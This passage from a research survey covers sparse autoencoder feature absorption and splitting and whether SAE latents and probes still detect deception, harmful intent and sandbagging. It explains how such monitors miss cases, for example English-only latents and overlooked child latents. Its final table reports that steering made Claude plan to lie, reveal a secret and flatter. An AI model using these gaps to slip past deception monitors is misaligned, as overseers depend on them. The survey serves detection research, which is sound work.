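The absorption rate is based on the missing tokens instead. For each letter, the researchers collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which the main latent, and any other pieces of a split, are all silent. They then estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens. A token counts as absorbed if one latent's effect on $m$ exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The rate is

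$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter}}.$$

If the main latents miss more than 200 tokens for a letter, the researchers test a random 200 of them. Suppose the probe finds 1,000 S tokens and the main latents miss 300. If 120 of the 200 tested tokens pass, the estimate is 180 absorbed tokens, a rate of 18%.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and say that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work as well. They consider the rate a conservative estimate because it ignores several kinds of absorption. A main latent that fires weakly doesn't count as silent, so the rate would miss the synthetic case in which the parent's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.22. It would also miss absorption split between two latents. Around layer 18, Gemma 2 2B moves information about the letter from the word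 to the position where it will write the answer. Ablating latents on the word has little effect after that, so the measure works only for layers 0 to 17.

The rate could also be too high in places. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated its false positives. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.025 is a weak filter, because activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, and with that many, roughly one unrelated direction in nine would exceed the threshold by chance. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the ablation. But calculating the rate doesn't include removing the probe's direction, the step that settled the "short" case, so a latent that affects spelling for some other reason could be counted as absorbing. This is probably uncommon, because most of the absorbing latents had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, which chance would seldom produce.

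SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the first-letter task and, according to *AbsTopK* (2025), the 0.03 threshold for splits. It replaces the ablation. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, SAEBench measures how much each latent contributes to the activation along the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues had suggested a version of this, in which a latent $l$ with activity $a_l$ and decoder direction $d_l$ counts as absorbing if

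$$\frac{a_l\,d_l\cdot\hat p}{x\cdot\hat p}>\tau,$$

where $x$ is the activation and $\tau$ is a chosen share. The calculation is much faster and works at every layer. But it shows only which latent carries the direction, not whether the model's answer depends on that latent. Rates from the two methods are also not directly comparable.

### Width, sparsity and other models

Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested. These included the Gemma Scope dictionaries, L1-penalized SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs for the Llama model. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 0.35. Rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, as one would expect if absorption is a way to use fewer active latents. They varied greatly from letter to letter but showed no clear pattern by layer.

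No single L0 setting avoids the problem. The average F1 of first-letter latents was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. Tuning a dictionary to keep one concept intact may therefore damage another.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change which letter the model names by setting the latent for the true first letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual level. This often worked in the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, and it worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. But these results are averages over words, and the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption is a plausible explanation for the unaffected words, because setting an inactive latent to zero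 changes nothing and leaves the letter's direction in place, but the experiment did not check each of those words for an absorbing latent.

Of these results, the effect of width matters most for ontology refinement. A wider dictionary has more specific concepts, but its general concepts become less reliable. Several groups have tried to prevent this by changing how SAEs learn.

### Nested dictionaries

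Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained one for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents. Its first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally the whole set. Apart from a term that revives unused latents, the loss is the sum of the errors at all these sizes:

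$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat x_m\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat x_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents.

The earlier example of a parent and one child shows why this discourages absorption. The parent occurs on 25% of inputs, and the child on 5%, always with the parent. Suppose the inner dictionary has a latent for the parent only. On inputs with both features, the squared error is 2 if that latent doesn't fire, because the inner reconstruction is zero, and 1 if it does, because only the child's direction is missing. Full absorption therefore adds 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 to the average error. With an L1 penalty and $\lambda=0.2$, it reduces the penalty by at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 in each of the two dictionaries, or 0.02 in all, so full absorption now increases the loss.

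Bussmann and colleagues compared their design with BatchTopK, a form of TopK that limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. With 40 active latents on average, SAEBench gave these results:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss in reconstruction is small relative to the large fall in absorption, but training also took about 50% longer. When the researchers ran the language model on the reconstructions, the two designs damaged its predictions about equally, at least at higher values of L0. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and kept a general latent for female names that fired on both.

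Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench's tests, absorption also got worse as width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents in all seven designs except Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated each dictionary only once, so small differences between designs mean little, but the gap between 0.49 and 0.05 is large.

Later work has weakened some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. They did especially well on two tests of whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others, but Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 audit by Chanin that recommends against both. One test ranked a dictionary of the true features, with exactly the right activations, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The audit did not examine the absorption score, so it does not weaken that evidence.

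A more basic objection is that nesting builds a hierarchy into the dictionary even if the language model doesn't have one. On synthetic data with unrelated, equally common features, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 0.03%. This is an extreme case, since most real concepts are related and some are more common than others, but it shows that the design can fail badly when its assumption of a hierarchy is wrong. The inner dictionaries are also prone to hedging, so a general latent that fires on every case may still mix in related concepts.

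A Matryoshka SAE keeps the general concept available alongside its refinements. In this respect it resembles the multi-level world models that Soares and Yudkowsky expected a capable agent to have, although a researcher chose the SAE's levels.

### Trees of latents

In a Matryoshka SAE, nothing records which latents are the children of which. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign each child to a parent and allow it to fire only when the parent does. If $f_c$ is the activity that the encoder computes for the child and $f_p^*$ is the parent's final activity, the child's final activity is

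$$f_c^*(x)=\begin{cases}f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x)>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Latents at the top of the tree have no such restriction. Each level, together with the levels above it, must also reconstruct the activation, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method moves unused children to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

This rule forbids full absorption. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs and about as little as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed the activations better than either. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to describe what the previous ones left over, had the best reconstruction of all but also the most absorption.

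The rule only requires the parent latent to fire above zero. A parent firing at 1% of its usual strength would still let the child fire, and the child would carry nearly all of the parent's direction. A measure that counts only silent latents would not detect this absorption.

Cao and colleagues found that weak activity of this kind can also make unrelated latents look like parent and child. Researchers often identify a latent's children by coverage, which requires that the child almost never fires without the parent. In a Tree SAE, one latent fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It had a sensible child for Monday, but also one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent fired faintly on political words. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on a fifth of all tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

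Their solution is to train a linear probe to detect when the child fires, then check that the decoder directions of both parent and child align with the probe's direction. The time latent passes this check for Monday and fails it for the political words. But the check isn't enough without coverage, because a latent for number prefixes, which fired on "Mon" and "Poly", matched the Monday probe even better than the time latent did. Anyone tracing what became of a "deception" latent would need both tests, since a latent can fire alongside deception without representing a kind of deception.

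Tree SAEs met both criteria more often than the other designs, but not always. They also had more latents that never fired, because a child latent with an unsuitable parent has few chances to learn.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the model

Neither nesting nor trees take account of what the language model does with a concept. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, select latents partly on that basis. They train a Matryoshka SAE and give each latent in its smallest dictionary a score on every token:

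$$\text{score}=\lvert a\,(g\cdot d)\rvert$$

Here $a$ is the latent's activity and $d$ is its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the language model's prediction loss, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in the activation. The score is a quick estimate of how much the latent affects the model's next-word predictions. Martin-Linares and Ling rank the latents by the 99th percentile of each one's scores and keep the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total.

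This group becomes the core of a new SAE, which keeps only the group's encoder directions and starts everything else from random values. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 core latents had survived the last two selections. Martin-Linares and Ling also trained an SAE with a random core of the same size. That SAE almost stopped using its core, while the SAE with the selected core kept using its own, so the selection had found directions useful for reconstruction.

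SAEs built on the selected core had lower absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. However, finding the core takes seven full training runs, and at the lowest values of L0, automatic descriptions fitted the latents much less well. The main comparison also favors the new method because its core latents are exempt from the sparsity limit, which reduces the benefit of silencing a general latent when a specific one fires. In a fairer test, Martin-Linares and Ling applied the limit to all latents and found similar overall trends, which suggests that the exemption doesn't fully explain the lower absorption.

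The method keeps a core latent's detection direction fixed but resets the decoder and firing thresholds in each round, so the latent could respond to much the same inputs while contributing something different. A latent's effect on next-word prediction is also different from its importance to people. For example, a latent for a rare, dangerous form of deception might score low because it seldom changes a prediction.

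### From spelling to deception

The reasons to expect absorption in abstract concepts are mainly theoretical. The proof that absorption lowers the loss requires a parent concept and a child concept, but they don't have to involve letters. If flattery always counts as deception, then flattery is a child of deception, just as "short" is a child of "starts with S". The "Lily" example also shows that absorption can affect a concept about meaning, though a simple one.

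The rates are much less likely to carry over. First letters are common features with strict hierarchies, and every word in the vocabulary is a potential child. Deception is rarer, and the boundaries between its kinds are disputed. When the synthetic hierarchy had exceptions, absorption was only partial. Absorption also increases sparsity in proportion to how often the child occurs, so a general deception latent would probably stop firing on common kinds of deception first. A rare kind might have no latent of its own, and the general latent would then be less likely to stop firing on it.

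After studying spelling, Zhang and colleagues turned to meaning and tested families of nouns, such as fruits, in Pythia-160m. Adding a family's parent direction to the activations at layer 6 made the model more likely to name the right category. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and random directions had smaller effects. But adding the direction of a single child, such as "apple", had the same median effect as adding the parent's. As with "short", the members' directions could produce the general concept's effect. This could be because the SAE's latents had absorbed the parent's direction or because the language model itself represents an apple partly as a fruit, and adding directions cannot distinguish these explanations.

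Their experience also suggests that methods for single latents may not transfer easily. They had preregistered a test of which latent was most active on each prompt, but the number of children in a family dominated the scores, so they compared whole families instead.

Absorption would be even harder to measure for deception. A first letter belongs to one token, and the model can output it as one token, so researchers know where to ablate and which logit to measure. Deception may depend on what a speaker knew several paragraphs earlier, and no single next token shows whether the model has detected it. The absorption rate also relies on the probe being correct when the latent doesn't fire. For spelling, anyone can check the probe against the word. If a deception probe fires on a passage and the deception latent doesn't, the latent may have missed a real case of deception, or the probe may have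 learned to detect something else, such as fiction or a hostile tone.

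## Whether finer latents still detect deception and harm

Templeton and colleagues published a list of safety-related latents from two of their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with widths of 1 million and 34 million. The list gives only a rough idea of how the vocabulary for deception and harm changes as a dictionary grows, because the researchers were collecting examples, not tracing which latents descend from which. Tests on labeled data are firmer evidence about detection, but few of them compare widths.

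### Weapons, harm and deception at two widths

The list has 90 latents, 22 from the narrower dictionary and 68 from the wider one. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions.

Biological weapons look most like a case of feature splitting. The narrower dictionary has one listed latent for them, and the wider one has at least eight, including ones for smallpox, terrorist groups using biological and chemical weapons, and the accidental release or misuse of dangerous agents. But the descriptions overlap, with three covering biological weapons in general and two covering altering viruses so that they spread more easily. Either these latents differ in ways the descriptions miss, or some are redundant. The descriptions would be little help in choosing one of the three general latents for an alarm.

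The wider dictionary's deception latents cover people tricking others, institutions misleading the public, people lying about what they have done, and people befriending someone with an ulterior motive. The narrower dictionary has related latents for secrecy, betrayal, and things that seem harmless but are dangerous. None of its listed latents covers deception in general, so the list cannot show whether such a latent existed and split.

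Another latent in the wider dictionary responds to "treacherous turns", a term in AI safety for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. It responds most strongly to more ordinary examples, such as a company that changes its behavior after an acquisition or a platform that adds advertisements once it dominates its market. The list also describes this latent as people revealing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits these examples better.

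Templeton and colleagues also found a general harm latent that fired on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this latent had the largest estimated effect on the word "cannot" in the model's refusal. A broad concept of harm therefore seems to have affected the model's behavior, at least for that prompt.

They warned that "messy feature splitting" could produce illusions, and that some of their results might change if fine-grained concepts related to AI or dishonesty were grouped into latents differently. They had seen no evidence of this. However, they searched mainly by giving the model targeted prompts and inspecting the latents that fired. This is a good way to find latents, but it can easily overlook the cases a latent misses. They also had trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on text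 that fits its description, and expected this to be harder for abstract concepts. They said they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety.

### Seven matches out of 22

In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader checked whether each of the 22 latents from the narrower dictionary had a related latent on the list from the wider one. Seven did and 15 did not. Here are some of each:

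| Latent at width 1 million | Related latent at width 34 million |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons or warfare | Biological weapons and viruses |
| Making weapons or drugs | Making drugs, often illegal ones |
| Seeming benign but being dangerous | People fooling or deceiving others |
| Steps in building a nuclear weapon | None |
| Phishing or spoofing attacks | None |
| Betrayal and double-crossing | None |
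| Harm and abuse | None |

The reader concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of latents, so whether a dictionary contains an important latent might depend on the training seed.

A commenter replied that the list was not exhaustive, and said they were 80% confident that the wider dictionary had counterparts for at least some of the 15. The reader found this plausible but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the examples, since some of the pairs matched so neatly. The commenter seems right, because Templeton and colleagues did not set out to list every relevant latent. A latent's absence from the list is therefore only weak evidence that the dictionary lacks it.

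Another commenter pointed out that many of the wider dictionary's latents were dead, meaning they never fired. Even with about 65% of them dead, it had about 12 times as many working latents as the narrower one. A concept common enough to have a latent in the narrower dictionary should usually have one in the wider dictionary too, unless more specific latents have taken over its cases. Dead latents are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gaps.

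The count also depends on who does the matching. The wider dictionary has a latent for scam emails, which is close to phishing, and one for people revealing their true goals, which is close to betrayal. A third, for violence, illegality and other offensive content, could be a successor to "harm and abuse", but the reader had matched it with a latent for criminal behavior. Accepting these three pairs would raise the count from seven to ten.

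More importantly, the tally allows only one successor for each latent, but a split produces several. "Making weapons or drugs" counts as matched because there is a latent for making drugs. The weapons half may have gone to a latent for bomb-making, which the reader matched with planning terrorist attacks. The tally therefore measures whether similar descriptions recur, not whether the successors cover all the cases the old latent covered.

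### What an alarm could miss

An invented example shows why coverage matters. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful passages and 99,000 harmless ones. In a wide dictionary, a general harm latent fires on 700 of the harmful passages. Three narrower latents together fire on 240 others, and no latent in this group of four fires on the remaining 60. Each of the four also fires on 100 harmless passages, and no two fire on the same harmless passage.

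| Latents in the alarm | Harmful passages found | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General latent only | 700 | 70% | 100 | 87.5% |
| General latent and all three specific ones | 940 | 94% | 400 | 70% |

Adding the specific latents recovers most of the missed cases but quadruples false alarms. More training data for the general latent's threshold would not help with the 240 cases, because that latent does not activate on them.

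Recall of 70% also doesn't show which cases are missing. Suppose the 240 passages are 120 about phishing, 80 about blackmail and 40 about biological weapons, the most dangerous kind, and that these are all the passages of each kind. The general latent then catches none of the passages about biological weapons. A developer who found the latents for phishing and blackmail but overlooked the third would reach 90% recall and still miss all 40 passages about biological weapons.

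A developer with labeled examples could find the missing latents by checking which ones fire on the 300 passages that the general latent misses. Without labels, the developer has to rely on latent descriptions or similar decoder directions, and either could lead to the wrong latents.

### One latent or twenty for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents could detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to do well on unfamiliar data, because it would have fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data than a linear probe on the raw activations.

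The training set combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless requests from another. To make both kinds harder to recognize, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to some harmful requests. They also made some dangerous-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. They labeled a request harmful based on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

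The researchers used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless transformations not seen in training. The researchers scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A latent that fired on 70% of harmful requests and no harmless ones would score 0.85, because ties count as half.

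A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes on a single latent did much worse and failed to fit even the training data. After further training of the SAEs on chat data, the best single-latent probe came close to the linear probe in some cases. Probes on five or more latents closed most of the gap on familiar data, and those on about 20 could fit the training set. But these probes still did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks and datasets. Overall, the extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

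We would expect using 20 latents instead of one to help if "harmful intent" had split, but also if it had never been a single concept in the dictionary. Smith and colleagues had expected it to be a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence. Their results do not show whether any single latent in a narrower dictionary worked better.

Splitting cannot explain all of the loss. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which includes all active latents. It scored within 0.002 of the probe on raw activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, which raised the chance of ranking a harmful and a harmless request in the wrong order from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. If the dictionary contained every successor of a split concept, a probe on the reconstruction could combine them. The dictionary must therefore have lost or distorted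 some information that the original probe used.

The latents did help to clean the data. A latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues considered the results disappointing and gave basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because other groups had also reported negative results. They also noted that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior.

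### Width and the number of latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and emotions. For each task, they trained a probe on the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared SAEs of many sizes for Gemma 2 9B, then focused on widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million.

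Averaged over the tasks, dictionary width had little effect on the probe's score. The score improved when the probe could use more latents or when the dictionary had a higher L0. For their main comparisons, the researchers used 16 latents when they wanted an easily interpreted probe and 128 when they wanted better performance.

This is somewhat reassuring about refinement, since a wide dictionary seems to keep about as much usable information as a narrow one. But the researchers selected latents and trained a new probe for each dictionary, using up to 1,024 labeled examples, whereas an alarm attached to one old latent is not refitted this way. The experiment is closer to a developer having people label deception again after every change of dictionary than to an agent having to transfer an old concept by itself.

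*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) comes closer to testing individual latents. The method generates new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checks whether the latent fires on them too. Human judges could not tell the generated texts from the real examples. Many latents with clear meanings still failed to fire on many of the new texts, and average sensitivity fell steadily as autoencoder width increased.

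These results are compatible if wider dictionaries spread the same information over more latents, as splitting and absorption would both do. A probe that can choose many latents then does as well as before, even though each latent covers less. Another possible explanation is that wider dictionaries also have more latents for rare concepts, and these latents may be less reliable because they have fewer training examples. Average sensitivity also doesn't measure how well latents detect deception or harm specifically.

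Kantamneni and colleagues found little reason to prefer latents to raw activations. For each of 113 tasks, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first without SAE probes and then with them included. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also had no consistent advantage when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were incorrect.

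The tests on unfamiliar data revealed more about how latents fail. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. They checked the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent was most active on English and completely inactive on French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't include this limitation. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, however, fired strongly on text about the bridge in several languages, so we can't tell from a description alone whether a latent is limited to one language. If a deception latent were limited to English, a detector that relied on it could score very well in English tests and miss the same lie in French.

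### Probes that learn one kind of lie

Work on deception from 2026 raises a further difficulty, because linear probes also transfer poorly. In Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the training examples contained fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 of them and tested the probes on four quite different kinds of deception. They compared the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with the latents of an SAE of width 131,072 at the same layer. A standard linear probe gave these AUROC scores:

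| What makes the response deceptive | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge that it has | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Latents and raw activations performed about equally badly. The results in the last row are worse than guessing, so the probes tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. On another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the same kind of probe scored only 0.13 or 0.14 on this test, depending on the layer. Reversing its decisions would produce a good detector, but knowing to do that would require labeled examples of this kind of lie.

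Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and recorded the activations. New probes trained on half of each test set scored between 0.61 and 0.92 on the other half, and the scores were almost the same with SAE latents as with raw activations. This dictionary therefore kept most of the usable signal about deception, at least after the follow-up question. Because the probes could use all the latents, splitting a deception latent would have lowered their scores only a little, so the results don't show whether a single deception latent is enough.

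Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on the Mistral model's raw activations, using one kind of lie at a time. The best kind to train on depended on the test and the layer. For example, training on omissions worked best for detecting denials of hazardous knowledge, which are a kind of concealment. Training on all three kinds together was never best. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that "deception" may not be one linear feature in the layers they studied. If so, a wider dictionary that has only specific deception latents might be describing the network correctly rather than losing a general feature.

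Another study points to a different conclusion. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama 3.1 8B either deceived someone or was honest. They tested the probes on three other datasets, two about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test.

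| Test | Ordinary linear probe | Probe with the best directions |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 |

The other insider-trading dataset was less informative, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it. Yoo and Skapars built the better probe by reducing the activations to the 100 directions along which the training data varied most, then searching for a small subset, usually 8 to 15, that worked well on the new dataset. They still trained the probe's weights on role-playing scenarios alone. This shows that some directions carry over to other kinds of deception, but ordinary training gave too much weight to other directions.

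The search used labeled examples from the new datasets, which a developer would not have for an unforeseen kind of deception. So Yoo and Skapars also asked a language model to describe each direction and judge whether it would carry over. This raised the score to 0.881 for the insider-trading report but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. The directions that carried over seemed to represent the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly, while those that ordinary probes used seemed more specific to role-playing. These interpretations come from examples and descriptions, and the researchers did not ablate the directions to check them.

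If that interpretation is right, losing general latents would make deception harder to detect. A dictionary with separate latents for insider trading, sandbagging and lies told in role-play could detect all three once someone had found those latents, but it might have no latent for a fourth kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars did not test SAEs of different widths, so this remains a prediction.

### Split, never learned or mislabeled

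A latent called "deception" can miss deceptive passages for at least three reasons. Other latents may have taken over some of its cases. The dictionary may never have learned the concept, even though the network represents it. Or the latent may represent something else, and another latent may do the job its description promised. Comparing four detectors on the same labeled passages can help to tell these apart:

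| Cause | Latent chosen by description | Best single latent | Probe on many latents | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept was split | Misses cases | Misses cases | Works | Works |
| Concept was never learned | Misses cases | Misses cases | Misses cases | Works |
| Latent was mislabeled | Misses cases | Works | Works | Works |

If the probe on raw activations also fails, the problem may lie in the network, the examples or the probe, so the comparison provides little evidence about the dictionary.

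On familiar data, the harmful-intent results fit the first row, since one latent failed and about 20 worked. On unfamiliar data, the lower score of the probe on the reconstruction points partly to the second row. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. Possible ones included an incomplete dictionary and a concept too fuzzy to be a simple function of a few others. They also noted that a dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as relevant ones, in which case nothing would lead a probe to favor the relevant ones.

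The first row has a weakness, because a combination of concepts would produce the same results as a split. Many latents might detect fraud because the dictionary divides "fraud" into kinds, or because it represents "money", "false statement" and "victim" separately. To establish a split, researchers would need to show that one latent in a smaller dictionary covered the cases that several latents now share.

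Mislabeling is easier to demonstrate. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search by description would have missed it. Relying on the score alone can also mislead. Another latent separated human from AI-written text with a score of 0.82, but it mostly fired on punctuation, because the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a period. Anyone who labeled it "AI-written text" because of that score would mostly have been detecting punctuation.

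A description based on a latent's strongest examples may also fail to fit its weaker activity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is related to the bridge only when it fires strongly, which is less than 10% of the times it fires, according to an estimate made by eye. Most of its weaker activity is on text that Anthropic's own automatic method rated irrelevant to the bridge. If a deception latent behaved the same way, an alarm triggered by any activity above zero could produce mostly false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce them but would also miss real deception that activates the latent only weakly.

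Small changes in wording can also change which latents fire. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many latents that the noun alone activates. People would expect the longer phrase to keep the noun's meaning, since a "polite lie" is still a lie. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) separated the effects of script, wording, language and meaning in Gemma 3 27B. Script had the largest effect and meaning the smallest, and the pattern was nearly identical for dictionaries with 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Some of these failures may therefore have little to do with how finely a dictionary divides concepts.

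All these comparisons also assume that the passages' labels are correct. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On such sentences, the latent agreed with the majority more often than a linear probe trained on the original labels did. People disagree about white lies and bluffing at least as much as about grammar, so some apparent misses by a deception latent could be labeling errors.

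A more decisive experiment would test dictionaries of several widths, all with the same L0, on one set of carefully labeled deceptive passages. If splitting were the main cause of missed cases, the best single latent should find fewer of the deceptive passages as width grows, while a probe on many latents should do about as well at every width. The sensitivity results make the first prediction plausible, and the results on 113 tasks support the second. None of the deception and harm studies above makes this comparison.

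## Whether finer latents still change the same behavior

Suppose a small dictionary has one deception latent, and a larger one instead has five latents for different kinds of deception. A developer who steered the model with the old latent must decide what to do with the new ones. The new latents' decoder directions give a rough idea of whether steering with them can still produce the old effect.

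### Steering with five children

Let $p$ be the parent's direction, with length 1, and suppose that each child's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it:

$$d_i=0.8\,p+0.6\,r_i$$

The remainder $r_i$ is whatever is specific to that child. Each remainder has length 1 and is at right angles to $p$ and to the other remainders. In the average of the five directions, the parent's part is still 0.8, but each remainder shrinks to 0.6/5 = 0.12. Together the remainders have a length of 0.12 × √5, or about 0.27, so the cosine between the average and the parent is

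$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2+0.27^2}}\approx 0.95.$$

The average is closer to the parent than any child is. For changes of equal length, the comparison looks like this:

| Direction added | Part along the parent | Part outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.00 | 0 |
| One child | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average of five children | 0.95 | 0.32 |

A group of child latents can therefore still share an effect on behavior, even though each one adds its own side effects. For example, steering with the fraud latent alone might make the model's output both more deceptive and more focused on money.

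Raising all five children to the parent's old strength would be a mistake, because their combined push along $p$ would be four times the parent's. If the five kinds of deception rarely occur together, ordinary text would seldom put the network in such a state. Raising each child to only a quarter of the parent's old strength would match the old push.

### When the shared effect is lost

This calculation depends on the children being fairly similar to the parent. The "short" latent, which carried the effect of "starts with S" in the ablation experiment, had a cosine of only 0.12 with the letter's direction. Averaging five such latents would give a cosine of 0.26, and reaching 0.95 would take more than 600.

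It also depends on the remainders being unrelated. If every pair of remainders had a cosine of 0.5, the average of five children would have a cosine of 0.86 with the parent, and adding more children could never raise it above 0.88. The remainders could be related in this way if most of the deception in the training data came from novels. All the children would then contain some of the fiction direction, and averaging would not remove it.

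Even a perfect match in direction doesn't guarantee the same behavior, because the rest of the network is nonlinear. A small push may have no effect on a later layer, while a slightly larger one has a strong effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a latent can make a coherent contribution to a model's behavior without pushing the output toward the same words each time. It proposes repeating the same intervention in different contexts and measuring how consistent the latent's effects are.

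Overlooking a child latent matters more when removing a concept than when adding one. If the developer misses the fraud latent, the average of the other four children still has a cosine of 0.94 with the parent, so raising deception works almost as well as before. But if the developer tries to suppress deception by setting the children to zero, the omission leaves fraud untouched. Only the fraud latent is active on a fraudulent passage, so zeroing the other four removes none of the parent's contribution.

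Unlike ablation, subtracting a fixed direction from every activation has an effect even where the latent is inactive. On a bluff, where the fraud latent is inactive, subtracting the fraud direction removes 0.8 of $p$. It also pushes the activation 0.6 away from whatever is specific to fraud, which may have other effects. Subtracting a single child's direction can therefore suppress the whole family, while ablating that child suppresses only its own cases, so results from the two methods are not interchangeable.

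Absorption creates a similar imbalance. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, a fully absorbed child's decoder direction is the sum of the parent and child directions, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. If flattery were a fully absorbed child of deception, raising the flattery latent should also push the model toward deception in general, while setting the deception latent to zero would leave flattery unchanged. This is a prediction, because the proof concerns reconstruction, not steering.

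### Secrecy, internal conflict and honesty

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping latents, which means holding a latent's activity at a chosen value whatever the input. Several of their experiments concerned honesty:

| Latent | Clamped to | Change in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | 5 times its maximum | Planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret |
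| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2 times its maximum | Revealed a word that it would otherwise have claimed to forget |
| Openness and honesty | A raised level (the text gives no figure) | Answered the same request accurately |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times its maximum | Praised the user lavishly for inventing a well-known saying |

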